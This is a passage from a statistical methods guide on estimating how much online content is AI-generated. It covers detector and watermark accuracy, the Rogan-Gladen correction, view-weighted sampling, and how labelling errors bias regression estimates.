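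Ten visual detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Eight general-purpose models caught 52% and wrongly flagged 6%. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. Small edits were the hardest to detect. The team had the originals of 20 edited pictures, and for 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions as real. These figures may be too favourable, since the collection contains only fakes that somebody had exposed or the creator had disclosed.

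Detectors catch a smaller share of images from newer generators. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six systems on images from X posts that volunteers had annotated as misleading through Community Notes. The test set contained 10,866 AI images from 2023 to 2025 and as many real images with false captions. The detector RINE caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, fell from 82% to 62%. False-positive rates stayed roughly level. An automated procedure identified the AI images, and its AI labels matched manual checks 91% of the time, so label errors alone are unlikely to explain RINE's decline.

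A trend like that can distort a study of change over time. If the true share of AI images on a platform had doubled over those three years, RINE would have flagged about the same share of the platform's images at the end as at the start, because its detection rate had almost halved. New benchmarks include recent generators, and *AIGI-26* (2026) covers 26, 12 of them from 2026, but they can't include generators that haven't been released.

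There is little evidence on how well detectors work on video. The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools for *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). Few of the tools could analyse video, and those that could had mixed results. Fake audio was easier to detect. The tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones, and most missed AI edits to real photographs.

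### From the benchmark to the data

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checked Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts before using them, and neither made a mistake. That result may not hold elsewhere, because a detection rate is an average over a particular mix of AI content, and a benchmark's makers choose its mix. Suppose that half the invented platform's AI posts came from plain prompts, 30% imitated a personal style and 20% went through a humanizer. With detection rates of 100%, 90% and 3%, close to Pangram's in the tests above, the overall rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.2 × 3% ≈ 78%. Nobody knows these shares for a real platform. The accuracy of image detectors also varies between datasets. One visual detector in Yu and colleagues' comparison averaged 95% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on fakes and on real photographs) on eight other benchmarks, but 60.6% on theirs.

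Researchers can measure false positives on their own kind of material if they have some that is older than capable generators, because any flag on it must be an error. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of Karr and colleagues' 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. With a sample that small, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 900 wrongly flagged posts on the invented platform. The rate may also have changed since then, for example if people now write more like the chatbots they use.

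Old material contains no AI content, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a detector misses AI text. It also doesn't help them interpret flags on new material. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but the team could not tell how many of these authors had used AI. Researchers in the admissions-essay study could likewise estimate false positives but not misses, because they did not know which applicants had used AI. Researchers can measure misses on AI texts they generate themselves, but the results apply to the people under study only if the prompts resemble theirs.

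### Why the errors are selective

A labelling error is selective, or differential, when it is related to the outcome being studied. Detectors are prone to such errors because they respond to style and wording, which also affect whether people share a post or admire an essay. In Karr and colleagues' sample of recent abstracts and AI rewrites of them, detector scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary (correlations of 0.30 to 0.35). Pangram flagged 26.6% of the original theology abstracts and 2.1% of the original chemistry abstracts. Theologians may use more AI, but a detector that reacts to abstract vocabulary would produce a gap in the same direction.

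On the invented platform, suppose that 30,000 of the human-made posts are polished and 60,000 are plain, and that 30% of viewers share a polished post and 15% share a plain one. The average sharing rate for human posts is still 20%. A detector that wrongly flags 2.5% of the polished posts and 0.25% of the plain ones has a false-positive rate of 1% and flags 900 human posts, just as the platform's labels do. But 750 of those 900 are polished, so they have an average sharing rate of 27.5% and are miscounted as successful AI posts.

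Detectors can also miss some kinds of AI content more often than others. A creator who gives the model examples of a personal style may get posts that readers like better and detectors miss more often. With images, detection may instead rise with reach. General-purpose models sometimes recognise a fake because they know about the event, so they probably detect famous fakes more easily than obscure ones. They also use captions and visible marks. When Yu and colleagues cropped such surroundings out of 126 images, these models' detection rate fell by 12.8 percentage points on average.

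### Watermark checks

A watermark check looks for one company's mark, not for style as such. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When a model writes, several next words are often equally good, and a random number decides among them. The watermark generates that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. No word becomes more common overall, but anyone with the key can work out which choices the key would have produced and count how many match the text.

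In a simplified case, a text contains 100 choices between two equally good words. A person's choices match the watermark key about 50 times by luck, give or take 5, while a fully watermarked text matches all 100 times. If the model chose only 20 of the words and a person chose the rest, the expected number of matches is 60, and about 1 in 35 entirely human texts would match at least that often. The check therefore works poorly on texts that the model only lightly edited, and on short texts, which contain fewer choices. Factual passages and code also give the model fewer free choices, so the watermark is weaker there. As a result, detection varies with the kind of post, even though the check ignores tone.

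By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, though on several older models some user settings can make the mark unreliable. Anthropic's checking tool was in private preview, and independent researchers could apply for access. Other large developers signed the same EU code of practice as Anthropic, but each has its own key, so the Claude check can't recognise their text. Provider tools for images were also patchy. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 AI companies and found no public detection tool for seven. Only one of the other tools recognised all of its own company's images.

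A match shows that Claude probably processed the text, but Claude may have written it or only heavily edited it. Matches also include translations, which Pangram excludes. The absence of a match shows much less, because the text may have come from another company's model, an open-weight model with no watermark, or Claude before marking began. It may also have been paraphrased or be too short. Suppose Claude wrote 2,000 of the invented platform's 10,000 AI posts and the check found all of them with no false positives. Among the 98,000 posts with no match, 8,000 would still be AI content, or 8.2%, compared with 10% of all posts before the check.

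## Correcting estimates of how much AI content there is

On the invented platform, 10% of posts are AI content but only 6.9% carry an AI label. That 6.9% includes human posts labelled by mistake, which partly offset the AI posts that went unlabelled. A researcher who knows how often each error happens can calculate the true share from the labelled share. The same calculation works for a detector's flags.

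### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let q be the share of all items that have a flag. AI content makes up a share p of the items and receives flags at the detection rate d. The human-made remainder receives them at the false-positive rate f. Together:

q = pd + (1 − p)f = f + p(d − f)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. On the invented platform it gives (6.9% − 1%) / (60% − 1%) = 10%. Subtracting f removes the flags that would appear even if there were no AI content, and dividing by d − f makes up for the misses. If d equals f, the detector flags AI and human content equally often, so its flags provide no information about p and the formula divides by zero.

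Some studies subtract f from q but don't divide by d − f. According to Visokay and colleagues, Russo and colleagues did this for conference peer reviews and reported the result as a lower bound. It is a lower bound because q − f equals p(d − f), which can't be larger than p. On the invented platform, the lower bound would be 5.9%.

The uncorrected share of content labelled as AI can be too low or too high, depending on how common AI content is. Misses and false positives cancel out when the true share is p = f / (1 − d + f), which is 2.4% with the platform's rates. The labelled share is too low when the true share is above 2.4% and too high when it is below. When the content is rare, false positives can make up much of what is labelled. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe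 how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling system wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flagged items are false detections. Deepfakes are much rarer than AI content in general, so a study of them faces the same problem.

### When the error rates are wrong

The formula is only as good as the two rates that go into it. Here is the same 6.9% under different assumptions:

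| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed detection rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 60% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 3.5% |
| 7% | 60% | −0.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 18.4% |

These alternatives are realistic. Only 33% of the deepfakes found in searches for risk words had a label, and a detector in one of the studies below wrongly flagged 4.5% of ordinary English web pages. The negative share is a clear sign of error because, apart from chance, a platform can't have fewer flags than its human posts alone would produce. Rounding it up to zero would hide that error. The 3.5% estimate is just as wrong, but the error is harder to notice because the number looks plausible.

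Even well-measured rates leave some uncertainty. If researchers estimate q, d and f from separate samples, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

Var(p) ≈ [Var(q) + p² Var(d) + (1 − p)² Var(f)] / (d − f)²

Suppose researchers count the labels on all 100,000 posts and estimate the error rates from 200 posts known to be AI and 1,000 known to be human. The 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 8.5% to 11.5%. With only 200 human posts, it would be roughly 7.6% to 12.4%. At 10% prevalence, (1 − p)² is 81 times as large as p², so uncertainty about the false positive rate matters far more than the same amount of uncertainty about the miss rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore choose how many items to check based mainly on how many non-violating ones they need.

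Changes in the error rates can also create a false trend. If the platform's prevalence stays at 10% and its false-positive rate at 1% while its detection rate rises from 40% to 60%, the labelled share rises from 4.9% to 6.9%, a 41% increase. Detection rates do change this much, as Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% between the two 2026 audits shows. Correcting both periods with the later rate of 60% still produces a false increase, from 6.6% to 10%. Each period needs its own detection rate, which has to be measured at the time because researchers can't upload test files to a past version of the platform.

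### Weighting by views

Exposure has equalled prevalence on the invented platform only because every post had the same number of viewers. Suppose instead that every post gets 1,000 views except 1,000 popular AI posts, which get 21,000 each. Prevalence is still 10%, but AI content now receives 30 million of the platform's 120 million views, or 25%.

Suppose also that the labels are on 64% of the ordinary AI posts and 24% of the popular ones, perhaps because copies of popular clips lose their provenance signals. The overall detection rate is still 60%, since 5,760 ordinary posts and 240 popular ones are labelled. But those 6,000 posts receive only 10.8 million of the 30 million AI views, so the detection rate weighted by views is 36%. Wrongly labelled human posts add another 0.9 million views, which brings the labelled share of all views to 9.75%.

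Correcting that figure with the usual rates gives (9.75% − 1%) / (60% − 1%) = 14.8%. Using the view-weighted detection rate gives (9.75% − 1%) / (36% − 1%) = 25%, which is correct. The false-positive rate should also be weighted by views, though in this example it stays at 1% because the wrongly labelled human posts have average reach.

To get view-weighted rates, researchers have to check items from a sample that accounts for views. Pinterest draws a sample every day, giving posts a higher chance of selection if they have more views or a higher risk score from the company's moderation models. An AI model judges each sampled post, and Pinterest then divides by the selection probability when calculating the estimate, so a post with twice the chance of selection counts half as much. Human reviewers judge a random part of the same sample, and applying the same weighting to their verdicts gives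 view-weighted error rates. In three policy areas, using the risk score as well as views made rule-breaking posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

A study of AI content could use a detector's score in the same way. Even a bad detector would work, since its score only affects how likely each post is to be checked, though a worse one gives wider intervals. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the interval. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts that had been unlikely to be drawn carried nearly all the weight. In daily use, they publish the uncorrected figure unless the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, in which case they apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. The invented platform has a false-positive rate of 1% and a measured share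 of 6.9%, so it is past that point.

### Estimating a share without judging each text

Text offers a way around individual verdicts. Models overuse certain words, so the more AI text a collection contains, the more often those words appear. Visokay and colleagues credit Liang and colleagues with using such shifts to infer how much of the text in scientific abstracts AI had modified. Estimates of this kind treat the collection as a mixture of human and AI writing. If a share α of the texts is AI content, then for any word:

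share of texts with the word = (1 − α) × share among human texts + α × share among AI texts

Researchers measure how often certain words appear in human writing from texts older than ChatGPT, and how often they appear in AI writing from texts they generate themselves. Suppose that 5% of a platform's human posts and 45% of its AI posts contain at least one word from a list of words that AI favours. If 9% of all posts contain one, the AI share is α = (9% − 5%) / (45% − 5%) = 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with the word list as the detector. The list would be terrible for classifying single posts, because it misses 55% of the AI posts and half of the posts it flags are human. It works for estimating the share, provided that the 5% and 45% are right. In practice, researchers combine many words and choose the α that makes the observed counts most probable.

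The excess-vocabulary method, which Kobak and colleagues applied to biomedical publications, doesn't need the 45%. It compares the share of texts that contain the listed words with the share expected from earlier years. On the invented platform the excess is 9% − 5% = 4 percentage points, so at least 4% of posts must be AI content. The method misses AI posts that use none of the listed words or would have used them anyway.

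Both methods depend on writing habits that change. Bestvater and colleagues tracked several common features of AI writing on web pages published after ChatGPT's release. Words such as "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry" rose from 11.9 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 28.2 in late 2025, then fell to 26.0 in 2026, even though the detector was flagging more pages than ever. Em dashes fell from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 4.6 in late 2024, then rose to 11.2 in 2026. Someone relying on em dashes alone would have concluded in 2024 that AI text was declining.

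On the invented platform, if newer models used the listed words in only 25% of their posts, the old percentages would give an AI share of 5%. If people picked up the words from chatbots and 7% of human posts contained them, the estimate would be 14.5%. Liang's method can be updated for new models if researchers keep generating AI text, but they can't get new text that is certainly human. A whole-corpus estimate also can't show which posts are AI content, so it can't be used to compare their likes with those of human posts.

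### A corrected estimate for the whole web

Of the web-wide studies that Visokay and colleagues compare in their October 2026 paper, only their own corrects for both false positives and misses. Their data come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. For each of 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, they grouped sites into six tiers by how central they are in the web's network of links, drew sites from each tier, and picked random pages from each chosen site. This gave them 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 sites. They deliberately oversampled central sites and corrected for this at the end.

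The team scored every page with Open Pangram, a free version of the commercial Pangram classifier, and also ran Binoculars on pages with English text. They set the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. They then tested that rate on the thirty web snapshots from before 2022, where nearly every flag is a false positive. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English pages in these snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual pages, which contain English and another language.

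These errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector reacted to page templates. The benchmark false-positive rate of 1% was far too low for bilingual pages. With that rate and a detection rate of 72.5%, the Rogan-Gladen formula estimates that 38% of the bilingual pages from before ChatGPT existed contained AI text. The team also ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged, so the open version's flags on those pages were almost certainly errors.

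Misses were harder to measure because no one has a set of ordinary web pages known to be AI-written. The team used benchmarks instead and left out one that Open Pangram's developer had used for training. Excluding it lowered Open Pangram's measured detection rate on fully AI-written English from 89.9% to 72.5%. Using the higher figure would have made the prevalence estimate about 20% too low. The 36% detection rate for other languages came from a single benchmark of text from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test data covered.

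The team then put all of this into a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and narrows the range to the values that fit the data. Here the unknowns are the prevalence and the error rates for each combination of language, text length, centrality and domain type. For a page that both detectors scored, the model calculates the probability of each pattern of flags. For example:

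P(both flag) = p × d₁ × d₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

The subscripts stand for the two detectors, and multiplying their rates assumes that their errors are independent given the page's true status. The control crawls provide most of the information about f, and the benchmarks provide most of it about d. Because the model estimates the error rates and prevalence together, uncertainty about the error rates carries over into the prevalence estimate. Finally, the team weighted each combination by the number of such pages on the web.

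The model's estimate of prevalence for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 22.9% to 24.4%. Prevalence rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English. It was 29.5% for .com pages, 6.1% for .edu pages and 5.8% for .gov pages. The two least central tiers of sites accounted for 79% of the growth.

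The estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. There are no control pages after 2021, so a rise in flags could mean more AI text or more false positives on human text that has changed. The data can't separate these explanations, so the team assumed that each error rate shifted once, when generative AI arrived, and then stayed constant. Under this assumption, 15 versions of the model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. Removing the shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small trial, the team instead let the false-positive rate drift between snapshots. The drift accounted for much of the recent increase, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22% depending on how much drift the model permitted. The credible interval therefore understates the real uncertainty. It is probably also too narrow because the model ignores similarities between pages on the same site.

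The estimate in effect depends on one detector, Open Pangram, because Binoculars contributed little. Binoculars had caught between 34% and 73% of the AI text in the English benchmarks, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. Either Binoculars misses far more AI text on the real web or many of Open Pangram's flags are wrong, and the fitted model corresponds to the first explanation. For non-English pages, which Binoculars didn't score, the estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across the 15 versions. Estimated prevalence was 30.2% for long pages and 15.2% for short ones. Part of that gap may not be real, because the model is based on the assumption that detectors catch AI text equally well at any length, and they tend to do worse on short texts.

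Prevalence rises with each tier, from 11.6% in the most central to 13.2% in the next and eventually 27.5% in the least central. Weighting each tier's prevalence by its share of PageRank gives a rough estimate of exposure, between 16% and 21%.

### Why the published figures differ

Other estimates for the web range from 10% to 50%. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) samples English pages from the Internet Archive by the month the archive first saved them, up to May 2025, and runs the commercial detector Pangram on each page's longest paragraph. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl and averages the results of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks.

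| Study | Which pages | What counts as AI | Corrected for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more | Nothing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | Detector score of 0.2 or more | Nothing | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with 500+ characters of main text, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | False positives and misses | 23.6% |
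| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | AI-generated or AI-edited | False positives and misses | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the archive, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | Nothing | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Mostly AI | Nothing | 49.9% |

The largest difference is between new pages and all pages. A snapshot of the web contains many pages from before ChatGPT, which lower the share of AI content. The first two rows show the size of this effect within a single dataset, although pages with a date may differ from the rest in other ways. Bestvater and colleagues compare their 35% with the 35% from the Internet Archive, but the match is partly coincidence, because their figure covers all pages dated after November 2022, while the other covers only pages that were new in the first half of 2025, when the share was near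 its highest so far.

The type of page sampled also affects the estimate. Graphite kept only articles and listicles, which excludes shop listings, forum threads and the home pages of small businesses. It counts an article as AI only if most of the text is AI, a stricter cut-off than the others use, yet it found the highest share, so the choice of pages must affect the estimate more than the cut-off does. However, Graphite also counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts, 6.4% of its articles, as AI. Counting them as human would lower the three-detector average by roughly two points. Dolezal and colleagues limited the influence of heavily archived sites, which gives more weight to small sites, where AI text is more common.

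Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 1.1% of the articles it generated as a test. Correcting for these errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula lowers Graphite's estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. But the test articles came from a simple prompt and a short summary. If the real detection rate were 80%, because some publishers disguise their AI text, the corrected share would be 62%. In the estimate for all English pages, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it detected 72.5% of AI pages, the correction would raise that estimate from 10% to 12.6%.

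That is still far from the 32.8% for English-only pages, even though both teams used Open Pangram. Leaving out pages with little text accounts for part of the gap. The thresholds may account for more of it, since one flagged about 1% of old pages in English and the other 4.5%. The inputs also differed, because Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text, while the 10% comes from full page text, where menus and footers may dilute the signs of AI.

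The studies also report different trends, but both can be true. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up after January 2025. If half of all new pages are AI content, the share among all pages keeps climbing towards 50%. For the climb to get faster, though, the web has to gain pages more quickly or AI has to spread in places Graphite didn't look, such as shop pages, company sites and other languages.

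## How mislabelled content biases an estimated effect

The labelling errors that distort a count of AI posts also distort a comparison between AI posts and human ones. On the invented platform, 30% of viewers share an AI post and 20% share a human-made one, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. A researcher who has only the labels finds that 28.7% of viewers share a labelled post and 20.4% share an unlabelled one, so the estimated gap is 8.3 points.

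### Errors unrelated to sharing

The gap shrinks because human posts lower the labelled group's sharing rate and AI posts raise the unlabelled group's. The labelled group is 87.0% AI content, so its rate is 87.0% × 30% + 13.0% × 20% = 28.7%. The unlabelled group is 4.3% AI content, so its rate is 4.3% × 30% + 95.7% × 20% = 20.4%.

To put this generally, write a₁ for the AI share of the labelled group and a₀ for the AI share of the unlabelled group. Let μ₁ be the average outcome of AI items and μ₀ that of human-made items. Then:

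average of the labelled items = μ₀ + a₁(μ₁ − μ₀)

average of the unlabelled items = μ₀ + a₀(μ₁ − μ₀)

observed gap = (a₁ − a₀) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

On the platform this is (0.870 − 0.043) × 10 = 8.3. Economists call the shrinkage attenuation. The result goes back to Aigner (1973), *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*. It applies to regression because regressing sharing on the label alone gives the difference between the two groups' averages.

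The derivation uses the same μ₁ for the AI posts in both groups, which assumes that viewers share labelled and unlabelled AI posts equally often. It also assumes that they share wrongly labelled human posts as often as other human posts. If these assumptions hold and the detection rate is higher than the false-positive rate, a₁ − a₀ lies between 0 and 1. On average, the estimated gap then has the right sign but is too small, and it is zero when the true gap is zero.

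An effect that shows up despite labelling errors should be real and, if anything, larger than estimated, but only if the errors are random and the analysis is a least-squares regression with one predictor. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) describe the belief that this holds generally as a widespread misconception. They reviewed 48 studies that had used machine-learning classifiers on text. Most (85%) reported how well the classifier performed, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

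Even random errors in the label can make a second variable appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that 80% of the platform's AI posts and 20% of its human posts are long, and that length doesn't affect sharing. A researcher studying length uses the label to hold AI status constant. Among unlabelled posts, viewers still share the long ones 1.4 points more often, because 15% of the long posts are AI content that the label missed, compared with 1% of the short ones. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen whenever a machine-generated label serves as a control variable.

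Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) add in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that bias describes the average estimate over many possible samples. A single small study can overestimate the true effect by chance even when labelling errors shrink the estimate on average.

### Why rare AI content makes false positives costly

Attenuation depends on how much of each group is mislabelled, which changes with the prevalence of AI content. In the table, the true gap is fixed at 10 points, the detection rate at 60% and the false-positive rate at 1%.

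| Prevalence | AI share of the labelled group | AI share of the unlabelled group | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.4% | 28.8% | 7.0 |
| 10% | 87.0% | 4.3% | 8.3 |
| 1% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.04% | 0.6 |

At 1% prevalence, 100,000 posts include 1,000 AI posts. The labels correctly mark 600 of them but also wrongly mark 990 of the 99,000 human posts, so most labelled posts are human. The 400 missed AI posts add little bias because they are a tiny share of the more than 98,000 unlabelled posts. At 50% prevalence, missed AI posts cause nearly all the bias because they make up over a quarter of the unlabelled group.

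Even at the platform's 10% AI share, the 900 false positives bias the estimate more than the 4,000 misses do. The observed gap would be 9.2 points with only the false positives and 9.6 with only the misses. A detector that caught every AI post but flagged 5% of human ones, the rate to which Li and Wan tuned theirs, would give a gap of 6.9, a larger bias than missing 40% of AI posts causes.

High overall accuracy does little to prevent bias. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) note in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* that error rates below 1% can still cause substantial bias. For example, a detector that misses 400 of 1,000 AI posts and wrongly flags 400 of 99,000 human ones is wrong about only 0.8% of posts. But only 60% of the posts it flags are AI content, so a true gap of 10 points between AI and human posts is estimated at 6.0.

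Differences in prevalence can also make an effect appear to vary between topics or years when it doesn't. Suppose AI raises sharing by 10 points on every topic, but makes up 1% of posts about politics and 10% of posts about careers. The effect estimated from the labels would be 3.7 points for politics and 8.3 for careers, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that AI writing increases sharing more for posts about careers. Similarly, if AI content on a single topic grew from 1% to 10% of posts over a few years, the estimate would rise even if the true effect stayed the same.

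### When the missed posts do better or worse

The attenuation formula does not hold if the labelling errors are selective, for example because popular clips lose their provenance signals when people copy them. The AI posts that the labels miss may then do better or worse than the correctly labelled ones.

In every row below, the labels still have a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the 10,000 AI posts still have an average sharing rate of 30%. Only the difference in sharing rate between caught and missed AI posts changes.

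| Sharing rate, caught AI posts | Sharing rate, missed AI posts | Observed gap (true gap: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 22.5% | 12.9 |
| 30% | 30% | 8.3 |
| 28% | 33% | 6.4 |
| 21.2% | 43.2% | 0.0 |
| 15% | 52.5% | −5.7 |

In the last row, the researcher would report that AI content reduces sharing, when it actually raises sharing by 10 points. That row requires a very large difference between caught and missed posts, but the 6.4 result requires a difference of only 5 points. The labels' accuracy is 95.1% in every row, so a researcher can't use it to determine which row applies.

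Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an exact formula for such cases. When only the misses are selective, it reduces to:

observed gap = (a₁ − a₀) × true gap + k × (outcome of caught AI items − outcome of missed AI items)

k = a₁ × (1 − d) + a₀ × d

Here d is the detection rate, and on the platform k = 0.870 × 0.4 + 0.043 × 0.6 = 0.37. The observed gap falls by 0.37 points for each point by which missed posts outperform caught ones. Most of k comes from the miss rate, because missing a popular post both removes a top performer from the labelled group and raises the average of the comparison group.

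Selective misses can therefore do more damage than false positives even when AI content is rare. With a difference of 5 points between caught and missed posts, labels with only the misses would give a gap of 7.4, while labels with only the false positives would still give 9.2. When the misses were random, they did less damage than the false positives. Farahat calculates that, when the true share is 3% and the label misses half of it, the two errors do equal damage at about 33 misses per false positive if the misses are random, and at about 1.4 if the average outcome for missed items exceeds that for caught ones by half the size of the effect. The reversal of sign also occurs in real data. In Farahat's LinkedIn job adverts, a language model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, and in one group of adverts its errors turned a remote pay advantage of about 5% into a disadvantage of about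 3.5%.

False positives can also be selective, and they can then create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose viewers share AI posts and human posts at the same average rate, 20%, and the detector wrongly flags 750 polished human posts and 150 plain ones. The share rate of the flagged group is still 1.1 percentage points higher than that of the rest, because the flagged group contains so many polished human posts, which viewers share more often.

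There is little direct evidence on the size of these differences for AI content. AI Forensics found no significant difference on TikTok, which is evidence against a very large one but doesn't rule out a difference of a few points.

### Why more data does not help

A larger sample reduces the luck of the draw, but it does nothing about the labels. If sharing rates vary from post to post with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the labelling errors are random, a typical study of the platform looks like this:

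| Posts in the sample | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the true 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 to 13.2 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 6.7 to 9.8 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 7.8 to 8.8 | close to 0% |

Only the smallest study's interval is likely to include the true effect, because it is so wide. The largest study gives a precise estimate of 8.3, but this is the gap between labelled and unlabelled posts rather than between AI and human ones. Battaglia and colleagues describe such intervals as having the right width but the wrong centre. Researchers who worry about their labels sometimes report more cautious standard errors, but these don't correct the bias in the estimate.

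The selective errors above make this worse. With caught posts at 15% and missed posts at 52.5%, a study of 100,000 posts would give an interval of roughly −6.2 to −5.3, which would be strong statistical evidence for an effect in the wrong direction.

### When the effect differs between posts

Researchers usually control for variables such as a post's topic rather than compare two raw averages, and the effect of AI may differ between topics. Suppose half of the platform's posts are about careers and half about politics, and 9,000 of the 10,000 AI posts are about careers. Suppose also that AI raises sharing by 11 points for career posts and by 1 point for political ones.

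| | Careers | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| AI posts | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| True effect | 11 | 1 |
| Gap between labelled and unlabelled posts | 9.3 | 0.5 |

The average effect on the AI posts is still 10 points. AI would have added an average of 5.6 points to the human-made posts, and the average effect over all posts is 6.0. A regression that controls for topic gives 9.8, even with perfect labels. It weights each topic by its number of posts times the AI share times the human share, which is 7,380 for careers and 980 for politics. Politics has a small weight because few political posts are AI content, so the data contain little information about the effect there.

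Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, shows that ordinary regression tends to favour the smaller group in this way. Under certain conditions, which this example meets, the estimate is a weighted average of the two effects:

regression estimate = w × effect on the AI items + (1 − w) × effect on the other items

w = (1 − p)V₀ / [pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀]

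Here p is the share of AI items. V₁ is the variance, among AI items, of the predicted chance that an item is AI content given the controls, and V₀ is the same variance among the other items. If the two variances are equal, w is 1 − p. With 10% AI content, the regression then puts 90% of the weight on the effect for the AI items. In the example with two topics, the variances differ and w is 96%.

The weights can reverse the sign of an estimate. Słoczyński reanalysed data on a US job training programme in which 1.1% of the people had taken part. The estimated effect on yearly earnings was +$928 for participants and −$6,840 for everyone else, an average of −$6,751 over the whole sample. The regression gave +$794 because it put 98.3% of the weight on the participants. The +$794 figure is a reasonable estimate of what the programme did for its participants, but a very poor guide to extending it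 to everybody.

The same goes for AI content. On a platform where AI is rare, a regression roughly estimates how AI has affected the posts that people chose to make with it, and this overstates the effect AI would have if everyone else on the platform took it up. The weights shift as AI spreads. When about half the items are AI content, as Graphite found for new web articles, the estimate is closer to the average effect over all items. It could therefore fall from one year to the next even if the effect on each group stayed the same.

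Labels add their own errors to this. On the invented platform, these errors reduce the estimated effect by about 15% for career posts and by almost half for political posts, where AI content is rarer. The regression estimate falls from 9.8 to 7.8. Farahat also points out that labels with more misses than false positives make the AI group look smaller, so the regression tends to put even more weight on the effect in that group. This barely matters here because the weight stays at about 96%.

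### From posts to people

When a study compares people instead of posts, the exposure is the share of each person's feed that is AI content. Random labelling errors can then make an effect look too large.

The labelled share of a feed depends on its true AI share, x, in the same way as for the whole platform:

labelled share = 0.01 + 0.59x

Suppose one person's feed is 5% AI content and another's is 15%. Their labelled shares are about 4% and 10%, so the measured difference is 5.9 percentage points instead of 10. If the extra AI content makes the second person believe 2 percentage points more false claims, the researcher attributes that increase to a 5.9-point difference in exposure. The estimated effect per unit of exposure is then 1 / 0.59 ≈ 1.7 times the true effect.

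Epidemiologists know this problem from studies that compare towns by the share of residents exposed to something. *Effects of Nondifferential Exposure Misclassification in Ecologic Studies* (Brenner, Savitz and colleagues, 1992) showed that the resulting overestimate can be extreme. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) gives an example with two groups of 1,000 people, in which exposure raises the risk of a disease by 70 percentage points, but 20% of exposed people are recorded as unexposed and 20% of unexposed people as exposed. Comparing individuals then gives an estimated increase of 42 points, while comparing the two groups gives 117, which is impossible because a risk can't rise by more than 100 points. A person's feed is like one of these groups, with posts in place of people.

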